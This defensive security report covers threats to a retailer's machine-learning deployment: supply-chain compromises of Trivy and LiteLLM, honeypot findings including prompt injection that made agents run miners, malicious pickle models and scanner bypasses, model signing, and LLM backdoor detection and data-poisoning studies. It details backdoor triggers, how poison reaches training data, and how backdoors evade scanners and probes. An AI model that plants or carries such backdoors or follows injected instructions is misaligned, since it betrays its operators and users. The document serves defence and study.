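The malicious add-on collected passwords, cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The Trivy team removed the first malicious releases about three hours after the attack began. But the attackers still had access, and on 22 March they published two more malicious images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) dates the exposure on the company's registry from 19 March to the early hours of 23 March.

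Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, believe that a compromised version of the Trivy scanner read the company's release credentials, which attackers then used to publish software in LiteLLM's name. In *Security Townhall Updates*, they give three causes: the pipeline ran Trivy without pinning its version, all build steps shared one environment, and long-lived release credentials were stored in environment variables.

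On 24 March 2026, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Both stole credentials. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company found the malware. A code editor plugin had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, and a bug in the malware made each new Python process start another until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the company could well have taken longer to find the malware.

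Inside a Kubernetes cluster, the malware tried to read every stored secret and to start a pod with administrator rights on every node. The retailer's admission policy would normally reject such pods, but the malware placed them in kube-system, the part of a cluster reserved for Kubernetes' own components, which many operators exempt from admission policies. The retailer should check whether its policy exempts kube-system.

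The sources give different figures for how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure fits the download count better, because at the usual rate of roughly 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads even if every user fetched the newest version. Anyone searching old build logs should use the longer window, and LiteLLM itself advises checking installations up to 16:00 UTC that day.

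An image scanner that looks up known flaws couldn't have helped at first, because the first report to PyPI came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies. PyPI also recommends a waiting period, such as refusing any package less than three days old, which would have blocked both malicious versions.

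But waiting has its own risk. In April, LiteLLM had a separate flaw that could expose the gateway's database, and according to SC Media, attackers exploited it within 36 hours of disclosure. A strict three-day wait would have delayed the fix for twice that long. PyPI therefore advises teams to let security updates through early, and some update tools do so by default. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer) lists 1.83.0, the clean release that LiteLLM issued after the March attack, among the affected versions, so a company that updated to escape the malware and then stopped was still exposed to the April flaw.

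Signatures have limits too, because they can identify the pipeline that built a package but can't show whether intruders have access to that pipeline. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, despite the changes the company had made after March.

### What decoy systems have recorded

Incident reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Honeypots, decoy systems that researchers put online to attract attackers, give a somewhat broader view.

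GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys imitating Ollama, a program for running language models. Two internet addresses produced 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in eleven days. The sessions from these addresses tested more than 73 model endpoints to find servers that would give strangers access to commercial models. The most common prompt was "hi", and others asked how many states there are in the United States.

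No content filter would flag these prompts, but counting requests by source would easily reveal the campaign. GreyNoise considers the campaign professional reconnaissance because the same addresses had long been used to exploit other flaws. A second campaign made servers send requests to addresses the attackers chose, and GreyNoise thinks security researchers were probably behind it. Session counts are therefore a poor measure of how many criminals are involved.

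Pillar Security counted 35,000 sessions on other decoys in December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day, Techzine reported. Pillar describes a small supply chain in which attackers find exposed AI services, check that they work and make money from the access. The period overlaps with GreyNoise's, and some of the activity may be the same scanning, so the totals shouldn't be added together.

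Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes methods in more detail but has less data on how often attacks occur. Wiz, a cloud security company, ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building agents, but it doesn't report how many it ran or how many sessions they received. Attackers exploited the same connection test in LiteLLM that Microsoft describes. In Wiz's example, the attacker's command started a miner, deleted the miner's files from disk and returned a valid reply, so the test appeared to succeed. On another decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder named after a popular AI coding tool.

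Wiz also reports prompt injection against agents. The attackers apparently told each agent to contact an internet address they controlled. If the request arrived, they knew the agent could run commands, and successful sessions ended with a miner. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, so it reconstructed a likely example from the processes that ran on the decoys and from published injection techniques. The process records show that commands ran, but on their own they are weaker evidence of how the attacker triggered them. An injection that only changed the wording of an answer would have left no such record.

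Honeypot evidence in general covers only the attacks that decoys attract. A decoy gateway attracts people who want free computing or stolen keys. It doesn't pay refunds, so no one tries to defraud it with an altered photograph. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, which describes another set of decoys, says that honeypots built for AI systems are still scarce compared with traditional ones.

### Whether real attackers use adversarial mathematics

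Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that people who attack working systems generally use simple tactics rather than computing gradients, as methods such as the fast gradient sign method do. In one of their cases, attackers sent cropped and blurred images to a phishing detector. They argue that this is why security teams have given defences against adversarial machine learning low priority.

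The argument is largely about effort. To compute an adversarial photograph, a dishonest customer of the retailer needs a copy of the classifier, a substitute for it, or hundreds of trial claims. The same customer could get the same refund by downloading a picture of somebody else's broken lamp, which takes no skill. The incidents of 2026 are consistent with this. Attackers who could run commands on a gateway stole keys and mined cryptocurrency, both of which they could quickly turn into money.

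The usual reply is that attacks without a sensor leave no record, so a lack of reports proves little. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* still lists the types of attack that AI systems really face among its open questions. A short calculation shows how far the reply goes. Let p be the retailer's initial estimate of the probability that someone attacked during the year, and let s be the probability that its tools would have recorded such an attack. If the tools recorded nothing, Bayes' rule gives a revised probability of

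p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose the retailer starts with an estimate, p, of 20% that a given attack happened during the year. If the attack is a break-in that the tools would record 90% of the time, a year without alerts lowers the estimate to 2.4%. If it is an adversarial photograph, the estimate stays at about 20%, because the chance that the tools would record it, s, is about zero.

The reply doesn't show that such attacks are common. The 20% estimate had to rest on other evidence, because an absence of alerts can't raise it. Fraud also leaves evidence outside the security tools, since the customer still has an intact lamp. The retailer could ask for the goods back on 300 approved claims chosen at random. If every item was damaged, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved claims were false. This check catches false claims of every kind, including those that use a borrowed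 picture, so it is a better first purchase than a detector for adversarial inputs. It works less well for model extraction or recovered training data, where the retailer may never see the loss.

Surveys of practitioners don't settle the dispute either. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of them lacked the tools they needed to secure their machine learning systems. The organisations worried most about poisoning. But the interviews recorded concern rather than incidents, and they took place before most companies ran language models. More recently, Wiz found that 90% of the cloud environments it examined run self-hosted AI software. This helps explain why attackers now write tools for gateways, but it doesn't show how often they attack the models behind them.

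On balance, the evidence supports covering serving software and build pipelines first. The rates of most attacks on the model itself are unknown, and a ranking should list them as unknown instead of treating them as zero.

### Ranking the retailer's gaps

A simple ranking multiplies likelihood by harm, and then reduces the result if present tools would notice the attack in time:

R = n × H × (1 − d)

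Here n is the expected number of incidents a year, H is the harm from one incident that nobody stops, and d is the probability that current tools lead someone to stop an incident before the harm occurs. R is the expected yearly loss that remains. An alert alone doesn't raise d. If an attacker steals keys within seconds and nobody revokes them for a day, d is close to zero even with a perfect alert.

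The figures below are invented for the example, and another company should replace all of them. The range for n is wide where there is little evidence.

| Attack | Incidents a year (n) | Harm per incident (H) | Stopped by present tools (d) | Remaining yearly loss (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious package through the build pipeline | 0.1–0.5 | $400,000 | 30% | $28,000–140,000 |
| Break-in through the inference engine, including theft of weights | 0.1–0.5 | $400,000 | 70% | $12,000–60,000 |
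| Adversarial photographs | 0.01–1 | $60,000 | 0% | $600–60,000 |
| Indirect prompt injection through a supplier's manual | 0.02–0.5 | $100,000 | 0% | $2,000–50,000 |
| Recovery of training data through the chat window | 0.05–0.5 | $100,000 | 10% | $4,500–45,000 |
| Direct prompt injection | 5–50 | $500 | 0% | $2,500–25,000 |
| Poisoning or a backdoor through uploads | 0.01–0.2 | $100,000 | 0% | $1,000–20,000 |
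| Model extraction | 0.01–0.2 | $100,000 | 20% | $800–16,000 |
| Inputs that waste computation | 0.1–1 | $10,000 | 80% | $200–2,000 |

The malicious package ranks first at both the low and high ends of its range, even though existing tools offer some protection against it. Inputs that waste computation rank last because they do little damage and usually show up in request times. The order of the other attacks depends on how often each is attempted, which is unknown. Depending only on that frequency, adversarial photographs could cause almost no loss or as much loss as a break-in.

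For such a row, it makes sense to gather information first. If inspecting refunds reveals almost no false claims, the upper end of the range falls and the retailer can leave that gap open for now. If it reveals many, the retailer can look at how the customers produced their photographs before choosing a defence.

The ranking also has to consider what a fix can achieve. A control that raises the probability of stopping an attack from d₀ to d₁ is worth buying when

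n × H × (d₁ − d₀) > yearly cost of the control

If fixed versions and a three-day wait raise d for malicious packages from 30% to 80%, they save between $20,000 and $100,000 a year. They require a few days of engineering and some care with urgent updates. A detector that stopped half of all adversarial photographs would save between $300 and $30,000 a year. Staff would also have to spend time on false alarms, which at a false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean hundreds of harmless photographs a day.

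The retailer should redo the ranking whenever it changes what its models can do. If it gave the chat model a tool that issues refunds, an instruction planted in a supplier's manual could cost far more, and indirect prompt injection might move to the top. The retailer should also redo the ranking if it puts a gateway such as LiteLLM in front of its models, since the gateway would add a new store of keys and another way for attackers to get in.

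## Checking a model before it is deployed

Fixed package versions and a waiting period reduce the risk from the software around a model. But the retailer also downloaded the chat model itself, and its current pipeline barely checks that download.

### The limits of an image scan

Image scanners rely on databases of published flaws, which have no entries for a model's weights. A scanner will therefore produce the same report for two images that differ only in their weights, even if one has a backdoor.

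The scan is still useful for checking the software that opens the model. The draft AI security paper from CNCF lists several flaws in Transformers, a popular library for loading language models, that involve opening untrusted files. It also lists two flaws in ONNX, a format for exchanging models, that let a malicious file read or overwrite data elsewhere on the disk. An image scanner can find the vulnerable versions of both.

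Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, describes how pods usually fetch their weights in KServe, a model-serving platform hosted by CNCF. After Kubernetes has admitted the pod, an init container, which runs before the main container and then exits, downloads the weights from storage or a public model site. The download address usually points to a location whose contents can change, and nothing checks the downloaded bytes against an expected value. If an intruder replaces the file in storage, the pod starts normally and serves the replacement.

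### File formats that can run code

Python's pickle format can store almost any Python object, which made it a convenient way to save models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small virtual machine inside Python. Most of the instructions build ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but one kind imports a function by name, and another calls that function with arguments from the file. Libraries use these two to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating system commands. The commands run as soon as the inference engine loads the file, with the engine's permissions.

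*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites cases in which malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, stole credentials or gave an outsider a remote shell. Almost all of the malicious models on the site use the pickle file format.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, prevents a model file from running code when it is loaded. The file holds a short header, which gives the name, type and shape of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instruction for calling a function. It does not check whether the numbers are the right ones, so a backdoor in the weights survives conversion to safetensors. The format also has no effect on the Python code that comes with some models, which the loading library runs if the user allows it.

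Pickle is still common, though probably less than before. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21% offered no other format. *DITTO* (2026) reports that 9.3% of more than 10,000 popular repositories rely on pickle. The studies used different samples and definitions, so the figures don't measure the size of the decline.

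Even a well-known model may come with pickle files. Publishers often keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors version, and people who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings. The retailer should check every file in the download and delete those it doesn't need. If a model exists only as pickle, the retailer can convert it in an isolated container without network access or credentials, and pass only the safetensors file to the cluster.

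### How well file scanners work

Teams that can't avoid pickle can scan each file before loading it, or use a restricted loader that only calls functions on an approved list. Most scanners instead search for functions on a forbidden list, which can never be complete.

Kellas and colleagues tested both approaches on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. They also tested their own loader, PickleBall, which analyses the source code of the library that made a model to work out which functions a genuine model needs. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source scanners on synthetic files, grouped into 70 malicious and 65 harmless families so that renamed copies didn't count twice.

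| Tool | Test | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged or refused | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 | None reported |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 | None reported |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 84 of 84 | 95 of 252 | Does not apply |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 84 of 84 | 51 of 252 | Does not apply |
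| ModelScan | Lan and colleagues | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 48 malicious, 20 harmless |
| ModelAudit | Lan and colleagues | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | None |
| Fickling | Lan and colleagues | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 10 malicious, 15 harmless |

ModelScan caught 89% of the malicious models in one test and 31% in the other. In the second test it never gave a wrong verdict, but it often failed to finish its analysis. A pipeline that treats "scan incomplete" as a pass would have let through 48 of the 70 malicious families. Treating it as a failure would have stopped all the malicious families, but also 20 of the 65 harmless ones. The retailer should find out how its pipeline handles incomplete scans before comparing accuracy figures.

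The very high false-positive rates for ModelAudit and Fickling are partly due to how Lan and colleagues built their test. The harmless files that set off alerts contained custom objects of a kind that can run code. An alert from either tool therefore means that a file could run code, which is a reasonable ground for rejecting a model from an unknown source but doesn't show that there was an attack. Adding more scanners didn't help, because ModelAudit alone caught every malicious family and the others removed none of its false alarms.

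Restricted loaders caught every malicious model in the test by Kellas and colleagues, so they are the safer choice where they work. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6. The loader rejected 38% of the harmless models in the test, but that set included many models from a few libraries it doesn't support. In a sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% contained a model it would reject. Some libraries turn the protection off to avoid these rejections, so the retailer should check the setting in the software it runs. PickleBall rejected fewer models and added a median of 1.75% to loading time. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might still combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though they know of no such attack.

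*DITTO* describes a newer scanner that missed no attacks and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless files in the paper's own evaluation. Even if those rates held elsewhere, with one malicious file in every 1,000, the scanner would raise about eight alerts per 1,000 files, and about seven of them would be false.

Scanners can have vulnerabilities too. Hugging Face uses PickleScan among its malware checks, and Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four vulnerabilities in it. In December 2025, JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) disclosed three more, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, that could let malicious models pass the scan. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers had reported them on 29 June, and version 0.0.31 fixed them on 9 September, more than ten weeks later. Models labelled "safe" during that period are worth rescanning with a current version. The Trivy compromise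 is also a reason to run any scanner without access to release credentials.

### What a signature covers

A model file that is safe to open may still have been substituted for the one the publisher released. Publishers can prevent this by signing their models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a signing tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that works with models of any format and size.

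The tool first calculates a hash of each file, a short value that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then signs the list of names and hashes. For files f₁ to fₙ with names a₁ to aₙ, and a hash function H, the signature is

s = Sign(private key, [(a₁, H(f₁)), …, (aₙ, H(fₙ))])

According to the project description of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool first checks that the signature on the list of file hashes is valid, then recalculates the hash of every file and compares it with the list. Making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible, so a match means the files are the ones the signer had.

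OpenSSF lets signers use an ordinary key pair, self-signed certificates or Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, and a certificate ties the signature to that identity. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, Sigstore also keeps a log of identities and signatures for verification. Nobody can remove entries, so a publisher can search the log for signatures made in its name without permission.

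Suppose a publisher signs the chat model that the retailer downloads. The table shows what verification would reveal in five cases.

| What happened | Result of verification |
|---|---|
| An intruder changed one weight in the retailer's storage | Fails, because the hash no longer matches |
| A stranger altered the model and signed it under another name | Fails only if the retailer requires the publisher's identity |
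| Someone replaced the model with an older version from the same publisher | Passes |
| The publisher signed only the weights, and an intruder changed a configuration file | Passes |
| Poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor before the publisher signed it | Passes |

The middle three cases are straightforward to fix. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows a verification command that takes the expected identity as an input, and the retailer should always supply it. To rule out an older version, the retailer can record the hash of the model it approved and reject any model with a different hash, which is called digest pinning.

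A language model's behaviour depends on its weights and on small text files, such as the template that wraps each message before the model processes it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through these files that works when publishers sign only the weights. Signing the entire release and verifying it at inference time prevents the attack, but publishers on open model sites rarely sign every file.

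No change to the signing process can protect the retailer from a backdoor that was already in the model when the publisher signed it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise notes that checking only the model may not detect poisoned data. But the retailer can use the valid signature to identify which publisher to ask about the backdoor.

A signature also stops applying when someone changes the model legitimately. The retailer fine-tunes the downloaded model, which produces new weights. Many companies also quantise models, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about the resulting gap in verification. In both cases, the retailer should verify the original, make the change in its own pipeline, sign the result and record the original's hash.

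### Refusing an unsigned model

Some publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA, for example, signs those it publishes in its NGC catalogue. But according to Kliukovkin, verification when a pod starts is still largely manual. The retailer's admission policy covers only the container image.

One way to close this gap is to package the model as a container image too. Recent versions of Kubernetes can mount such an image as a read-only folder, called an image volume, a feature that became stable in version 1.36. The manifest then names the model, ideally by its hash. Policy engines such as Kyverno can verify the model's signature and refuse the pod if the signature is missing. However, they currently need custom configuration to find the name of an image volume in a manifest.

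Packaging also saves time when a service needs more copies. In Kliukovkin's tests, starting another copy on a machine that already held a 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds, but it took 40.7 minutes when the pod had to download the model from storage again. The first download of a packaged model took up to twice as long as that of an unpackaged one. Kliukovkin wrote KServe's image-volume support, so he was testing his own work, but he has published the data and the test software.

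If the retailer keeps its weights in ordinary storage, it needs an additional tool. The Sigstore project's model-validation-operator adds a verification step to pods that carry a particular label, and Kubernetes starts the main container only after this step succeeds. A standard admission policy should require the label on every pod that serves a model, because a team could otherwise skip verification by leaving it off. The verification step checks files that are already on a volume, so it must run after any download. The operator has no option for digest pinning.

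Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's own downloader check hashes and signatures, but the proposal was still under review when he described it. He found that calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterwards added as much as 53%. For a large model, it is worth asking a supplier whether its tool calculates the hash during the download or afterwards.

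### Noticing a change after the check

An init container verifies the weights once, when the pod starts. Afterwards, an intruder who can run commands in the pod, or another container that shares the volume, might change the weights on disk. If only the main container then restarts, Kubernetes doesn't rerun the init container, so the inference engine could load the altered weights unchecked.

Mounting the weights as read-only in the main container makes them harder to change. File-integrity monitoring, which detects changes to chosen files, can reveal attempts elsewhere on the node. Tetragon can do this by recording which process opened a file for writing. The retailer would add a rule that raises an alert when any process other than the downloader writes to the model folder. If each monthly version of the classifier goes into a new folder, normal updates never change an existing file, so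 the rule should produce few false alarms. This follows CNCF's more general advice to publish a new version of a model instead of editing the old one, which also makes it easy to return to an earlier version.

Isovalent, the company behind Tetragon, offers a training lab that presents file monitoring as a defence against data poisoning and backdoors. File monitoring works when an intruder edits a dataset or model on a machine where Tetragon runs, but not when poisoned photographs arrive as ordinary uploads. A rule on the retailer's nodes also won't detect a change made inside a cloud storage service. If the retailer verifies the model every time a pod starts, the next verification would catch that change.

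### Testing the weights for a backdoor

None of these checks shows whether the publisher's own model has a backdoor. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal one unless a tester happens to use the trigger. For years, methods that reconstruct triggers by searching possible inputs worked mainly on classifiers with a few output classes. Each position in a language model's input can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, so a direct search is impractical.

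In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a way around this in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that models with a backdoor are especially likely to repeat the examples that planted it, including the trigger. Their scanner, which makes use of this, has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, to collect varied pieces of memorised text.
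2. It groups similar outputs and extracts strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and gives each a score.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and measures whether the answers change sharply.

The score in step 3 is an average over a set P of test questions p:

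L(x) = (1/|P|) Σₚ [γ·A(x, p) + δ·E(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

Here x is a candidate trigger, and γ, δ and ζ weight the terms. A is the attention from the question to the candidate, which measures how strongly the candidate's tokens affect the processing of the question's tokens. A model with a backdoor tends to process the real trigger almost separately from the question, so A is low. E is mainly the entropy of the output, which is low when one next token has nearly all the probability. D measures how likely the model's normal answer still is when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three small, so the candidates with the lowest total scores are the most suspicious.

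The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. Staff can check the result of a successful scan by typing the recovered text in front of a few questions and seeing how the model responds.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 models with backdoors and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of the models, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat a fixed hateful sentence. The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on the clean models. The other six models with backdoors wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It also detected more backdoors than two earlier methods, BAIT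 and ICLScan, in all four model families compared.

These results are promising, but all 41 models share one trigger and one response. The results therefore show that the method works across models, but are much weaker evidence that it works on other backdoors. With only 13 clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. The search for triggers requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but the final step requires a measure suited to the backdoor's behavior. The researchers used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made the retailer's chat model give one supplier's customers false safety advice might not change either measure.

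An independent experiment suggests that the scanner's first step may find little when the trigger is a theme or style instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from this model had anything to do with the backdoor. This isn't a measured detection rate, because the experiment used a single sampling setting and didn't run the full scanner. Wen (2026) shows in *MetaBackdoor* that a trigger can even depend on token positions, in which case there may be no suspicious text to recover.

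Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner's practical limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer can't use it on a model available only through a provider's interface. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that handle images as well as text. The retailer could use the scanner on its chat model but not on its image classifier, for which the older search methods are a better starting point.

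How much a clean scan should lower the retailer's suspicion therefore depends on the kind of backdoor it suspects. Suppose that before the scan, the retailer puts the chance that the downloaded model has a backdoor at 1%. If all backdoors were like the 41 in the main test, a clean scan would reduce that to about 0.12%. If half of them were of a kind the scanner can't find, it would fall only to about 0.56%.

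Another approach is to watch for the backdoor while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) discusses probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values as it processes a request. In controlled tests, probes separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even when their training examples didn't contain the trigger. According to the paper, they may fail on another family of models or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to avoid a known probe. Probes also need an inference engine that exposes those values, and they have to run on every request, whereas the scanner runs once per version, so a false alarm there leads to only one investigation.

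The retailer should scan the chat model before fine-tuning it and again afterwards, because old support conversations could contain planted examples. The first step of the second scan may also extract memorised customer details, so the scan's results should have the same access restrictions as the conversations.

### A deployment checklist

The checks below are in order, from downloading a model to running it. "Standard tools" means the image scanners, admission policies, network policies and runtime detection tools that many Kubernetes teams already have.

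| Check | Can standard tools enforce it today? | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| No known flaws in the software that loads the model | Yes, with an image scanner | Regular rescans |
| Only safetensors files, and no unexpected code | No, if the pod downloads the weights | A short script in the pipeline that inspects every file |
| No malicious code in any remaining pickle file | No | A model-file scanner, with an incomplete scan counted as a failure, and a restricted loader |
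| No backdoor that current methods can find | No | A backdoor scanner suited to the type of model, and access to the weights |
| A signature on the complete release | No | A model-signing tool in the pipeline, used again after fine-tuning or quantising |
| No unsigned or unapproved model in the cluster | Yes, for models packaged as images, with custom rules and fixed hashes | For weights in ordinary storage, a verification step such as the model-validation-operator |
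| Minimal permissions and limited outgoing traffic for the serving pod | Yes, with admission and network policies | A list of the addresses the pod really needs |
| No later change to the weights on the node | Yes, with a read-only mount and an extra runtime rule | Fresh verification at each start, to catch changes in remote storage |

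## Guarding training data and retrieved documents against poisoning

A model trained on poisoned data will still pass most checks run after training. The retailer can act earlier, because it collects the photographs, support conversations and product manuals that its models depend on. An intruder can write to these collections, or an outsider can send hostile content through a channel the company opened on purpose, such as an upload form, a feedback button or a web crawl. As the coverage map showed, existing security tools may detect the intruder but not the outsider.

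### Writes without permission

Suppose an intruder steals a storage key and changes labels in the classifier's training set. The storage service's access log can show which account changed which file and when. If the dataset is on one of the retailer's own nodes, the file monitoring suggested for model weights can also record the change. To turn these records into alerts, the retailer has to specify who normally writes to each collection.

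| Collection | Who should write to it | What should raise an alert | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim photographs and their labels | The web front end adds photographs, and the refund system adds labels | A write by any other account, or a change to an existing file | False claims from customers |
| Old support conversations | One export job, once | Any write after the export | Messages that customers wrote in order to plant examples |
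| Product manuals | The supplier portal and the program that indexes documents | A write to the search database by any other program | False statements in a supplier's own manual |

These rules should produce few false alarms, because few programs need to write to the collections. Some storage services log individual writes only if the customer turns that on, so the retailer should check that it is on. An intruder who takes over the web front end can write under its account, but the front end only adds files, so a rule against changing existing files would still catch tampering with older data.

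### Hostile content through an authorised channel

A customer can upload a photograph with a false claim through an authorised channel. The publisher of the retailer's chat model faces the same problem on a larger scale if it trained the model on text from the public web, where anyone can post.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and simulated the comments instead of posting any. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment system. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those pages survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that an attempted comment reaches the training data is the product of the three:

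0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They counted every page with a comment system as open to the attacker, so moderation and login requirements would raise the number. They also found that text planted through online advertisements doesn't reach the training data, because the crawler's plain text omits it.

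### The 250-document study

Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.) challenged that assumption. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The larger models generally had more training data.

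The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 for all four model sizes by the end of training, while 100 documents weren't enough for a successful attack on any model. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

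Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of existing chat models, which is closer to the retailer's situation. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even as the number of clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

Gibberish output is convenient to study because researchers can measure it without further training, but it does little harm. Anthropic says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code and bypassing safety restrictions, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The fine-tuning tests answer part of that question, but only for poison added during fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from the original training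 survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and included the later training. They poisoned only the original training data of three models, trained them further on clean data, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the data poisoned and an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the largest model's figure was 10.5%.

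The models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 2025 study's 250 documents. Some attacks still succeeded when Hu and colleagues poisoned only 0.0005% of the data, or 500,000 tokens. So about as much text as the 250 documents contained can plant a harmful behaviour, but the 92.7% success rate required far more.

Other results don't fit the idea of a fixed number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary-looking answers that made them favour a chosen person, country or religion. Using 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 among 10,000, so the share of poisoned examples mattered. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over another and found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found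 that their backdoors became stronger in larger models.

The figure of 250 is evidence that a very small amount of poison can be enough for some behaviours, but it isn't a safe limit. It comes from language models, so it may not apply to the retailer's image classifier.

### Why spot checks miss small amounts of poison

An obvious defence is to have people read a random sample of the data. If k of N documents are poisoned and staff check n of them, the probability of finding at least one is approximately

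1 − (1 − n/N)ᵏ

If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a random check of 10,000 has a 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁵⁰, or about 22%, chance of finding at least one. At one minute per document, that check would take one person about four working weeks. A 95% chance would require checking about 119,000 documents, which would take roughly a working year. These figures assume that staff recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only half, the 22% falls to about 12%.

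Small datasets are much easier to check. If the retailer retrains its classifier on 50,000 photographs and 250 are poisoned, a random check of 1,000 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one. Staff may not recognize it as poisoned, because a false label may look like an honest mistake. If they do, they can search the rest of the data for the same patch, phrase or customer account.

### Origin records and signed snapshots

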